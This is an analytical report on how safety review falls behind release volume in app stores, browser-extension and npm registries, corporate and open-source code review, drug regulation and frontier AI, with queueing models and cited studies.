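# When releases outpace safety review: software stores, package registries and frontier AI

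## What it means for review to fall behind release

Safety review is an examination meant to decide whether a product is safe enough for people to use. Apple examines phone apps before it offers them to the public, Google examines add-ons for its browser, and AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities. Even with good reviewers and good rules, review can fail because new products and new versions arrive faster than anyone can examine them. Reviewers then miss problems they would have found with enough time.

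AI has added to the review load of software stores by making apps quick to write. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) attributes a surge in app submissions to AI development tools. AI models themselves present the same difficulty because their makers release new versions in quick succession.

### Who publishes and who reviews

Apple reviews the apps that outside developers publish on its App Store. According to Apple's *App Review*, the company examines every new app and update, 90% of them in less than 24 hours. Once Apple has approved an update, most phones download it automatically. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives a weekly average of about 46.6 billion automatic updates, compared with 0.7 billion manual ones.

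A browser extension is a small program that adds functions to a web browser, often with access to the pages its user visits. Developers offer extensions for Google's Chrome browser through the Chrome Web Store, and Google reviews both first versions and updates. Every item goes through automated checks, and people also examine some, especially those that ask for sensitive permissions (Google, *Check on your review status*). Google also re-examines published extensions. It can remove them from the store and, if they contain malware, disable them on users' machines (Google, *Chrome Web Store review process*).

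A package registry is a public library of reusable code. Programmers build their own software from its packages, so a single harmful package can end up inside many products. The largest registry is npm, which serves the JavaScript programming language. GitHub, which runs npm, said in April 2026 that developers publish over 30,000 packages there each day, hundreds of them malicious. A new version ordinarily became available as soon as its maintainer published it, and a project set to accept newer versions could pull it in at the next installation. GitHub scanned every version but did not hold it back while it did so. That changed with GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), which introduced an automatic scan before a package becomes installable. The scan typically delays the package by about five minutes.

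A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The company that builds it usually decides when to release it, and its own staff do much of the safety testing. Outside testers sometimes examine the model too. An update can be a new model under a new name or a change to the model behind an existing service. Far fewer frontier models than apps come out in a year, but each takes much longer to examine, so the number of days testers get with a model matters a lot.

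### The terms

A release is the moment a new product, version or model becomes usable by people other than its makers. A review is an examination meant to decide whether a release, or a change on its way to release, is safe enough. Approval without such an examination is not a review. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes an option to hold a package until one of its own maintainers approves it with a second proof of identity. This helps stop a thief who has stolen a publishing password, but it doesn't require anyone to examine the code.

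A gate is a rule that holds back every release until it passes review. Apple and Google use gates, but npm had none until the summer of 2026.

Review capacity is the number of items that reviewers can examine per unit of time at a stated depth. Capacity depends on depth because a team that can read ten programs a day line by line might be able to scan ten thousand for viruses. Depth means what the reviewers do, such as which checks they run and how long they spend, not what they find.

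The review gap is the released items that nobody has reviewed at the stated depth. If a store releases 200 items and its reviewers fully examine 150 of them, the gap is 50 items, or a quarter. The exposure window is the time from when a harmful release becomes usable until someone blocks or withdraws it.

Review has fallen behind release when a shortage of capacity causes a review gap. In that case, the same reviewers would have examined the omitted items properly if they had been given more time.

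### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose *a* items arrive per day and reviewers can clear *c* per day. If *a* is larger than *c*, the backlog grows by *a* − *c* every day. With 110 arrivals and a capacity of 100, the backlog reaches 300 after a month, and an item that joins the end of the line waits three days. The wait grows by another day every ten days while the imbalance lasts.

Trouble starts before that point, however. Arrivals are irregular, and so is the time that each examination takes. On a quiet morning the reviewers run out of work, and they cannot save the idle hours for a busy afternoon. The simplest model of this in queueing theory, the M/M/1 queue, applies when *a* is smaller than *c*, and gives the mean time an item spends in the system (waiting plus examination) as

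1 / (*c* − *a*).

For a capacity of 100 items a day the results are as follows.

| Arrivals per day | Mean time in the system | Mean number of items in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.1 day | 9 |
| 99 | 1 day | 99 |
| 99.9 | 10 days | 999 |

In every row, the examination itself takes about 14 minutes on average, and the rest of the time in the system is waiting. Between the first row and the last, arrivals rise by 11% and the time in the system rises a hundredfold. In this model, the wait stays down to a couple of hours because reviewers are idle for a tenth of the day, though a manager may see that idle time as waste.

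The model assumes that items arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process) and that examination times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few long ones. It also assumes that a single reviewer takes items in order of arrival, that the queue can grow without limit, and that nobody withdraws. The results are long-run averages, and a queue that started empty would take many years to approach the 10 days in the last row. Real stores have many reviewers working in parallel and submissions that come in bursts, so the exact figures do not apply to them. They should still see a steep rise near the limit, because it comes from irregularity in general and not from these particular distributions.

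A second result needs almost no assumptions. Little's law connects the average number of items in a system, *L*, with the arrival rate and the average time *W* that an item spends there:

*L* = *a* × *W*.

*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) proves the law in a few lines. Suppose *N* items arrive during a period of *T* days that starts and ends with the system empty. If the number of items in the system is plotted against time and the area under the curve is *A*, the average number in the system is *A*/*T*. *A* is also the total time that all the items spent there, so the average time per item is *A*/*N*. Multiplying the arrival rate, *N*/*T*, by the average time per item, *A*/*N*, gives *A*/*T*, the average number in the system. The same area gives both averages because an item adds to its waiting time for as long as it is in the system.

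The law holds exactly over any finite period and for any order of service, and arrivals may speed up or slow down along the way. Little extends it to periods that begin with a backlog by counting the items already present among the arrivals. Its practical use is that two of the quantities yield the third. Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025, or about 25,000 a day. If the average submission spent half a day in the system, some 12,500 would have been there at a typical moment. (Half a day is an invented figure. Apple's 90% within 24 hours does not fix the average, since the remaining tenth could take a day and a half or a month.)

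Neither formula accounts for how thorough the reviews are, so a reviewer who approves everything without reading it has a very high *c* and a very short queue.

### Four responses to overload

A store that receives more submissions than it can review can let the queue grow, add reviewers, review less deeply, or release some submissions without review. It can also try to reduce the number of submissions.

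A hypothetical store receives 100 submissions a day and can review 110, so each submission spends an average of a tenth of a day waiting and under review. Submissions then double to 200 a day.

| Response | What changes inside the store | Time in the system | Items released per day without the full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the queue grow | Nothing | About 25 days for an item that joins after a month, and rising | 0 |
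| Add reviewers | Capacity rises to 210 | 0.1 day | 0 |
| Review less deeply | Capacity rises to 210 because each examination takes about half as long | 0.1 day | 200 |
| Let items past | Reviewers examine 100 and the other 100 go straight through | 0.1 day for those examined, none for the rest | 100 |

Developers outside the store can detect the first response by timing how long reviews take. Under any of the other three, the store appears to them to be keeping up, even though one keeps every user as safe as before and another puts every release in front of users after half an examination. Researchers who study code review inside companies have measured this kind of loss of depth, using records that a store's customers do not have. Automated review can belong in more than one row, because software that checks as much as a person did adds capacity and software that checks less reduces depth,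 with the same waiting time in both cases.

The Chrome Web Store gave a clear example of the first response in the spring of 2026. Benz (2026), in *PSA*, a notice on behalf of the store's team, announced longer waits after a surge in new extensions. Developers replied with complaints about updates that used to take hours or a day and had now been pending for a week or more. One, who reported over 200,000 installations a month, expected to wait 28 days to release a bug fix. Several asked Google to put updates from established developers ahead of new extensions. That would have helped them, but in the simple model a change in the order of service leaves the average time in the system where it was, so their gain would have been someone else's delay. (The average does fall if reviewers take the quickest cases first.)

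By August, waits were back to what the store considers normal. In *Chrome Web Store updates*, Bay (2026) credits better review processes and a new way of setting priorities, and announces a cap on how many extensions each publisher may offer, two by default. The cap took effect the day it was announced, so it can hardly explain a recovery that had already happened. That leaves fewer submissions, more reviews completed per day, or both. If Google did complete more reviews per day, the post doesn't show whether it did so with more staff, better tools or lighter examination, because it gives no figures on how thorough the reviews were.

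Apple states that its review process "seamlessly scaled" to the higher volume using both human reviewers and AI. It rejected about 23% of submissions in 2025, so some review is taking place. But the rejection rate is little evidence of how thorough that review is unless one also knows how many submissions deserved rejection. An increase in hastily made apps would raise the rate even if reviewers became less careful.

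OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?*, an unsigned critique, objects that GitHub published the typical delay for npm's new scan but not its catch rate or false alarm rate. That complaint is fair. The critique also argues that software must now be deciding what to block, because in April GitHub had a person confirm each detection before acting, and no staff could do that for hundreds of packages a day within five minutes. This inference is weaker, since five minutes is the typical delay across all packages and GitHub allows for holding suspicious ones for manual review. With hundreds of malicious packages among more than 30,000, nearly every publisher could see a five-minute delay while people took hours over the rest, so publishers can't tell from what they observe whether people or software make the decision to block.

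Stores do have a reason to keep details of their reviews private. Oliver Dunk, who works with extension developers at Google, wrote in the discussion under Benz's notice that even showing an item's place in the queue can reveal to bad actors how long reviewers spend on it. But withholding these details means that users have to take the depth of review largely on trust.

### What would count as closing the gap

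A shorter queue is poor evidence that a store has solved its problem, since three of the four responses shorten it. The better test is whether users are less exposed to harmful releases and reviewers have not made their checks less thorough without telling anyone.

Users' exposure depends on how many harmful releases become usable, how long each stays usable, and how many people use it in that time. Depth of review needs a separate measure, such as reviewer time per item or the share of planted test items that reviewers catch, because a loss of depth often would not show up as more recorded harm. Most of what a store knows about harmful releases comes from looking for them, so a store that looks less carefully finds fewer. Its count of harmful items can fall while its users' exposure rises. OpenSourceMalware asks npm for a similar measure, a catch rate that outsiders could compare with the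 older scan's.

Delay also matters because many submissions are fixes. The makers of Inssist, an extension with 600,000 users by their own count, wrote under Benz's notice that a browser change had caused a critical problem in their product and that the fix had been in review for seven days. If a fix closes a security hole, each day in the queue leaves users of the older, already approved version exposed for longer. Apple lets developers request a faster review for critical bug fixes, which avoids some of this delay.

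### Problems that resemble it

Legal scholars write about a "pacing problem", which sounds like the same thing. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, writes in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) that it arises when a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects cases of rules that stayed tied to the conditions in which they were written. In one case, the US Congress based legal requirements on an ozone standard without allowing for changes to it, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically.

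In such cases the rule lags, often by years. A review gap can open even when the rules are up to date. Chrome's policies on extensions were in force throughout the spring of 2026, but developers were waiting for reviewers to have time. The two problems therefore need different remedies. For outdated rules, Marchant recommends "soft law", meaning guidelines, private standards and codes of conduct that governments cannot directly enforce but can introduce quickly. Soft law would not help extension reviewers get through each day's submissions.

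David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people cannot easily predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and that by then it has become entrenched and hard to change. Even unlimited reviewers would not solve this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, because the information they need does not exist yet at the time of review. Collingridge advised proceeding in small, reversible steps and learning from each. Gradual release, where a developer gives a new version to a small share of users first, follows much the same logic over days.

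AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for the supervisors to judge. One way to distinguish this from overload is to give the reviewer a month for the item instead of an hour. If the reviewer still cannot tell good work from bad, the shortage is of skill rather than time. In practice the two shortages overlap, because difficult items take longer to review and so reduce capacity. Google lists broad permissions, large amounts of code and hard-to-read code among the things that slow its reviewers down. With frontier models it can be hard to say which shortage came first.

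A reviewer with enough time and skill can also approve something harmful if the developer hides the harm. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as, for example, puzzles or calculators and had then changed their behaviour to defraud users. A longer review might well have found nothing wrong with them. These apps belong in any count of users' exposure, but they are not evidence that Apple's reviewers were overloaded.

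### Two invented cases

Suppose a store has unlimited reviewers who examine every item within the hour and to the full stated depth, but they all took the same training course, which left out one kind of attack. Every harmful item of that kind gets through. By the definition above, the review gap is zero and review has not fallen behind release, even though users may be in serious danger. This result is right for practical purposes, because hiring more reviewers with the same training would not help. Depth has to refer to what reviewers do, because if it referred to what they catch, every mistake would count as a review gap and the term would no longer identify overload.

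A store with far too few reviewers also has a review gap of zero if it releases nothing until someone has examined it in full. The backlog grows every day and developers wait for months, which harms them and the users who need fixes, but every new release is still reviewed. If Google's reviewers were as thorough as usual in the spring of 2026, the Chrome Web Store was in roughly this position, and its backlog was a failure of service more than of safety. This position is hard to maintain, though, because every developer in the queue has a reason to press for faster approval, and the store can provide it immediately, with no visible harm, by asking its reviewers to look less closely.

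## How reviewers behave when the load rises

Stores reveal little about how thoroughly they review submissions, but software companies keep detailed records of code review. A programmer who wants to change a company's code normally opens a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague examines before anyone merges it into the shared code. The system logs who approved the change, when, and whether they left comments. Researchers can use these logs to track how thorough reviews are as the number of pull requests grows.

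### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of how heavily each developer used the tools.

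The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer began to use it. Early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues to begin with, so a plain comparison of users with non-users would have credited the tools with a difference that already existed. The basic model is

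log(*pull requests*) = *a* + *b* × *Adopted* + *c* × *Post* + error,

where *a* is a separate constant for each developer, *Adopted* is 1 in months when that developer used AI and 0 otherwise, and *Post* is 1 after June 2025. The coefficient *b* then measures a change within a developer's own record. A stricter version replaces *Post* with a constant for every calendar month, which removes anything that affected the whole company at once. Both versions assume that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues. Adopters' output was flat, relative to that trend, in the months before they started, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

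In the stricter version, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level at April 2026 levels of use. The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at the same time in early 2026, and the data cannot show how much of it AI caused.

The cause made little difference to reviewers. The number of developers had grown too, so the company's total pull requests were 3.1 times their early-2025 level. The pool of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so the load on each reviewer had about doubled.

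| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

In absolute terms, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, the number that a person reviewed grew about 2.4-fold, and the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The number that drew a written comment grew about 1.7-fold, slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. It seems that each reviewer had a fairly fixed capacity for reviews that produce comments, and that the extra changes got a silent approval or went to software.

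A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully, and may have less to write when software has already pointed out the obvious faults. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those with the company's AI label drew about 9% more human comments than the others after the target was set. They also took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. This suggests that review thinned because of the total volume, not because reviewers especially trusted AI's code.

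The review figures describe one company over time, without a comparison group. The before-and-after method used for individual developers does not apply to them, because automated review reached everyone at about the same time as the new target. A company that simply preferred cheap automated review could have produced the same table without being overloaded, but the waiting times make overload the likelier explanation. Among pull requests that received written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion before the surge, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the same measure peaked near 66 hours and then fell. The company had shortened its overall queue by sending a smaller share of changes through the slower human review, so a manager who saw only the overall figure would have thought review had recovered.

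### What reverts can show

The lost reviews matter little if they would not have caught faults. Programmers can undo a faulty change with a revert, a pull request that restores the earlier code. If lighter review had let through many more faults, reverts should have become more common. Instead, they made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests by the end of the period, and their share of a developer's own pull requests did not rise after that developer adopted AI.

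He and colleagues also looked for follow-up bug fixes. In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after an unlabelled one. But the author was also about 5 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these developers were probably more active in general, rather than repairing the earlier change.

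This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Automated reviewers may have caught much of what people used to catch, or the old human approvals may have caught little, and the data fit either explanation.

The revert figures are weaker evidence about faults that take a long time to surface. He and colleagues point out that growth in the number of pull requests dilutes the share that are reverts. The company's volume grew by roughly 9% a month. If developers always reverted the same fraction of changes six months after merging them, each month's reverts would come from an older, smaller batch of changes, and their share of that month's pull requests would be about 40% lower than it would be without growth. With a lag of one month, it would be only about 8% lower. Dilution could therefore hide a moderate rise in slow-acting faults, but not a large rise in obvious ones.

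Developers can also fix a fault without reverting a change. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests and 1.4 times for reverts. Some of the growth in fixes may come from AI tools writing pull request titles that are easier to classify. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the additional fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

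A more basic limit is that somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it. People notice a crash quickly, but a security hole can sit in a product until an attacker finds it, and code that nobody understands may cause no trouble until someone has to change it. He and colleagues state that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and that developers may have used AI for safer changes. These omissions are more serious for safety review than for ordinary product quality, because people who plant malicious code try to hide it.

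### Open-source AI projects

One company might be unusual. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) measured code review at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Their paper, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, proposes that auditors test whether AI developers understand their own work. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted only reviews and merges within eight weeks of a pull request's creation, so that older and newer pull requests had equal time.

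Bodkin and colleagues looked for traces of AI assistance in changes, such as a credit line that a coding tool adds, an account that belongs to an AI agent, or a branch name that such tools use. They put 42 accounts in a separate group, called "fleet operators", because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters. They describe these accounts as using automation to submit changes in bulk, but they chose the accounts by volume alone and draw no conclusion about whether AI wrote the changes.

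| Changes | Human review, early 2024 | Human review, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| AI use detected | – | 71% | – | 1.44 |
| Fleet accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.80 |

In the monthly counts, coverage outside the fleet accounts was 77% in both early 2024 and June 2026, counting changes with and without detected AI use together. With the fleet accounts included, coverage fell from 76% to 68%. Those accounts' share of merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%, and by the end most of their changes were merged without human review. The fall was smaller in the 332 repositories active in every quarter, where people still reviewed 44% of fleet changes in June 2026.

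The lower review rate for AI-assisted changes depends on how repositories are weighted. It appears when every pull request counts equally, which gives the busiest repositories the most influence. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted repositories by their number of core contributors, the rate in June 2026 was 78% with or without detected AI use. A few very busy projects may account for the whole difference.

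Comments per line fell by more than half, but much of that drop came from longer changes. The paper's counts imply that the average reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. The line counts include generated files and copied-in code, which reviewers would not normally read line by line, so the drop in comments per line probably overstates the loss of attention. Only 3% to 7% of the fleet accounts' changes had any inline comment, so their comment rate is based on very few changes.

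The method also misses much AI use. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026. They treat this as a minimum because some tools leave no mark by default and some merge methods erase the marks. Many changes in the table's first row must therefore be partly written by AI, which may be one reason the comment rates in the first two rows are so close. Findings from open projects also may not apply to AI companies' private code, where AI writes a larger share.

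*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. In its sample of public projects, no person had reviewed over 50% of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, about the same as for human-written changes. Maintainers seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first and then become more careful.

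How reassuring this is depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of the agents' changes, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had assigned it to the agent. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes receive more independent review than changes written by humans if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Bodkin and colleagues exclude only the account that opened the pull request, so if an agent has its own account, they count an approval from the person running it as a human review.

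### Deadlines at drug regulators

Drug regulation has a longer record of what happens after an approval, because regulators keep issuing warnings and withdrawing drugs for years. In 1992 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to collect fees from drug makers in exchange for faster decisions. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide 90% of new drug applications within ten months, and the fees covered about half of its spending on those reviews.

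Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have severe safety problems later. Of these drugs, 14% left the market or had to carry a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 3% of the others.

The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Daniel Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but replied that the FDA's own records were also missing some. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a handful of corrections was enough to cut the ratio between the two rates from nearly 5:1 to 3:1.

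*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), a follow-up covering a longer period, again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, it suggested that the harm arises at the end of a review, when the agency should be settling the label and the plan for managing known risks.

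Doubtful drugs may collect near a deadline because difficult applications take the longest, even if reviewers work as carefully as ever. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) partly avoids this problem by studying dates that have no legal force. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before the Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the United States or Europe. Cohen and colleagues believe that officials were trying to finish pending work before the holidays and the end of the year.

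Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, after the researchers allowed for the disease, the year and other factors. Drugs approved in December had not been under review for unusually long, which is evidence against the idea that agencies save hard cases for the end of the year. In years when an agency had approved few drugs before December, both the surge and the excess of adverse effects were larger. Either workload or a wish to improve a poor total could explain this. Cohen and colleagues could not separate the two because they did not know when agencies had rejected drugs.

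Cohen and colleagues suggest that haste leads to approvals rather than rejections because everyone can count approvals immediately, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear, and because companies and patients usually press for approval. A code reviewer is in much the same position, because a colleague is waiting for an answer today, while a hidden fault may not surface until next year, if ever.

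The drug evidence is disputed. Cohen and colleagues cite two analyses, one led by an FDA economist, that challenge the robustness of the 2008 result. The number of adverse effects reported also depends on how many people take a drug, and faster approval brings benefits that the researchers could not measure. Drug reviewers have months for each application, so these studies are better evidence about pressure to finish than about a large volume of submissions.

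### Slow the inflow, or let machines review

Programmers disagree about how to respond to a growing review queue. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay by the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), argues that projects cannot solve the problem by making room for a longer queue. The open-source project OpenClaw had over 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. Many pull requests in such a backlog become useless, because the surrounding code changes while they wait and their creators may lose interest.

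One response is to restrict contributions. Ronacher gives the example of Pi, which automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust and sometimes stops accepting contributions for a while. This keeps reviews thorough but turns away good changes along with bad ones. Volunteers can choose to do this, but it is much harder for a company whose management has just promised to double its output.

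The alternative is to let machines write the code, review it and respond to customers' complaints about it, with people adding a formal approval in the morning. Ronacher finds this unappealing but does not rule it out. The obstacle is that a machine can't be held accountable for its mistakes, so a person must be, and that person needs to understand what the machine has produced. Ronacher does not claim to know how accountability could work otherwise.

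To map this dispute, Agarwal and colleagues gathered 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads, used a language model to label the arguments in a random sample of 3,100, and worked out by hand how the claims fit together. Many of the writers say a heavier load makes reviewers skim and wears down their willingness to do the job well. Some add that polished AI code makes reviewers less wary.

Another common claim is that a long overload may leave reviewers less able to review well, even after the queue has gone. Reviewers learn a body of code, and improve at reviewing, by reading changes closely, and they miss that practice if they skim for a year. If so, a period of overload does more harm than the backlog alone suggests.

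These are opinions, and Agarwal and colleagues present the result as a theory for others to test. Their sources over-represent early adopters, include companies with products to sell, and may include AI-written text. The logs that He and colleagues analysed are better evidence that higher load makes reviews less deep, although they come from only one firm.

Supporters of automated review say that it finds real defects when it has enough context, including some that depend on several files. Critics say that it misses faults that appear only when a system is under strain, raises false alarms and gives people unearned confidence. Agarwal and colleagues reach no conclusion about its effect on code quality. The flat revert rate does not settle the question either, for the reasons already given. Testing automated review on deliberately planted faults would give a clearer answer.

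Some teams require human approval only for risky changes and leave routine ones to automated checks. In the accounts that Agarwal and colleagues collected, this can shorten waits, whereas requiring a person to approve everything lengthens them. But someone has to recognise the risky changes before anyone has read them closely. The study by He and colleagues recommends that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and that they set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside their targets for output. The company in that study had chosen the number of merged pull requests as its measure of progress, which does not show whether anyone read the code.

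## Human review before publication in app stores

Apple has reviewed iPhone apps before release since it opened the App Store in 2008, but for years it disclosed little about its reviewers. In 2020 Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple over its rule that iPhone users can get apps only from Apple's store. Apple defended the rule partly as a safety measure, so both companies had to produce evidence about how review works. Some of that evidence can be used to estimate how long a reviewer can spend on each app.

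### From submission to appeal

After a developer uploads an app with its description and keywords, Apple's software examines it in two ways. Static analysis inspects the code and files without running them and identifies details such as the special permissions the app requests. Dynamic analysis runs the app to see which files it opens, how much battery it uses and whether it asks for the camera or microphone. MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021) describes these checks, drawing on documents from the Epic case.

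A human reviewer sees the app next. In the UK Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Dr. Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025), Apple's head of App Review, Trystan Kosmynka, testified that static analysis extracts information to help the reviewer but does not decide anything by itself. The reviewer uses the app, compares it with its description and considers whether its requests make sense. For example, a noughts-and-crosses game that requests a user's health data would look suspicious.

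If the reviewer rejects the app, Apple gives the developer a reason. The developer can fix the app and submit it again, ask for clarification, request an appointment to discuss the result (on Tuesdays and Thursdays, if slots are available), or appeal to Apple's App Review Board.

Updates go through the same steps. Otherwise, a developer could get a harmless version approved and add something harmful later. Apple's guidelines also forbid apps from downloading code that changes their features, which would let developers make such changes without submitting an update. Some apps still change after approval, such as those Apple removed in 2025 after they became fraudulent.

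### Google adds a gate later

Google's Android store started without any review, then introduced automated scanning, and later added human reviewers. *Android and Security* (Lockheimer, 2012) announced the scanning service, Bouncer. It checked each uploaded app for known malware and ran it on a simulated phone to look for hidden behaviour. It also scanned apps already in the store. Google presented Bouncer as a way to improve safety without making developers go through an approval process.

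Lockheimer reported that downloads of potentially malicious apps fell by 40% between the first and second halves of 2011. This figure reflects users' exposure, and the fall is unlikely to result from less careful checking, because Google was checking more. But Google decided what counted as potentially malicious, and the figure leaves out any malicious apps its scanner didn't recognise.

Kim (2015) wrote in *Creating Better User Experiences on Google Play* that Google had been reviewing apps before publication for several months, with a team of experts looking for policy violations. Developers could still publish their apps within hours, and Kim said they had noticed no change. Apple's reviews took about seven days at the time, according to a news report that Gruber (2015) quoted.

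Google could have kept reviews this fast by hiring many reviewers or by having software clear most apps, and Kim's announcement does not make clear which it did. In 2019, Google lengthened reviews for new developers, according to Apple's court filing, and it now warns that some accounts may wait seven days or more. Apple's reviews, meanwhile, have become much faster.

### More apps, shorter waits

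The figures for late 2010 and March 2020 come from Apple's pre-trial filing (Apple, 2021). Those for 2017 and 2019 come from trial coverage by Cult of Mac and from 9to5Mac's *App Store review process has over 500 human experts*. The last row combines Apple's totals for 2025 with the speed it currently states. Where Apple gave a quarterly or annual total, the table shows the weekly average.

| Period | Submissions per week | Speed of review | Share rejected |
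|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2010 | about 15,000 | 71% of new apps and 84% of updates within a week | – |
| 2017 | about 100,000 | – | 33% |
| 2019 | about 92,000 | – | 36% |
| March 2020 | 70,000 to 115,000 | 85% within 24 hours, 94% within 48 | about 40% (all of 2020) |
| 2025 | about 175,000 | 90% within 24 hours | about 23% |

In late 2010, Apple took over a week to review more than a quarter of new apps. When MacStories later surveyed developers, 78% rated the speed of review as bad or terrible. By May 2016, approvals were reportedly faster (MacRumors, 2016). A drop in submissions could have explained faster reviews that spring, but not over the whole decade. By March 2020, Apple was handling between 4.5 and 7.5 times as many submissions as in late 2010, and finishing most of them within a day.

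A year after its 85% figure in the table, Apple said it reviewed 73% of prospective apps within 24 hours (MacRumors, 2021). The lower figure may cover only new apps, which in 2010 took longer to review than updates.

Submissions nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025, and Apple attributes the recent surge to AI tools. There is less evidence that AI has lengthened the usual wait. Choicely's *How Long Does App Review Take?* (2026), a page by a software vendor, reports average queue times of roughly 6 to 15 hours during 2026, plus an hour or two in review. This is consistent with Apple's figure of 90% of submissions reviewed within a day.

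Some developers wait far longer. One wrote in *App review expectations*, a post on Apple's developer forum, that reviews took closer to five days on average, and others there complain of waits of more than 30 days. These complaints are consistent with Apple's figure. At about 25,000 submissions a day, the slowest tenth is about 2,500 a day, so thousands of developers could be unhappy even if the typical wait has not changed.

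The last column of the table is more puzzling, because the share of submissions rejected fell from 36% in 2019 to about 23% in 2025, although a wave of careless AI-made apps should have raised it. Rejections grew by about a fifth, from 1.75 million to 2.1 million, while approvals more than doubled, from about 3.1 million to 7 million. Developers may have learned the rules, they may now send more small updates that give reviewers little to object to, or reviewers may have become more lenient. The totals are consistent with any of these explanations.

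### Twelve minutes per app

The trial documents put Apple's staff at 500 reviewers for 100,000 submissions a week. That is 200 submissions per reviewer per week, or 40 a day. With an eight-hour day and a five-day week, the average time available for each is

500 reviewers × 2,400 minutes / 100,000 submissions = 12 minutes.

Apple's figures for March 2020 imply that each reviewer handled 28 to 46 submissions a day, which allows about 17 minutes per submission in a quiet week and 10 in a busy one.

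These are probably overestimates. They assume that all 500 people review apps for the whole working day, although some of that time must go on meetings and on messages from developers whose apps they have rejected. On the other hand, reviewers need not divide their time evenly. If three-quarters of submissions were minor updates that took five minutes each, reviewers would have 33 minutes for each of the rest. (That split is invented.)

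In 12 minutes, a reviewer can open an app, try its main screens, compare it with its description and look over what the screening software flagged. That is enough time to catch a crude imitation of another app or a calculator that requests access to the user's photos. The reviewer can't also read the code, try every function or find something the developer has set to appear a week later.

Apple's guiding principle was to "review" apps and not to "test" them, according to an Apple document quoted in a pre-trial filing by Epic Games (2021). An Apple witness explained that testing would mean using most of an app's functions under different conditions and trying to make it fail. The first reviewers did not need much technical knowledge beyond how to use a Mac and an iPhone. Later job postings listed thorough knowledge of the two systems as helpful but not required.

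Apple therefore had no review gap, since every app got the examination that Apple intended, but the examination was light.

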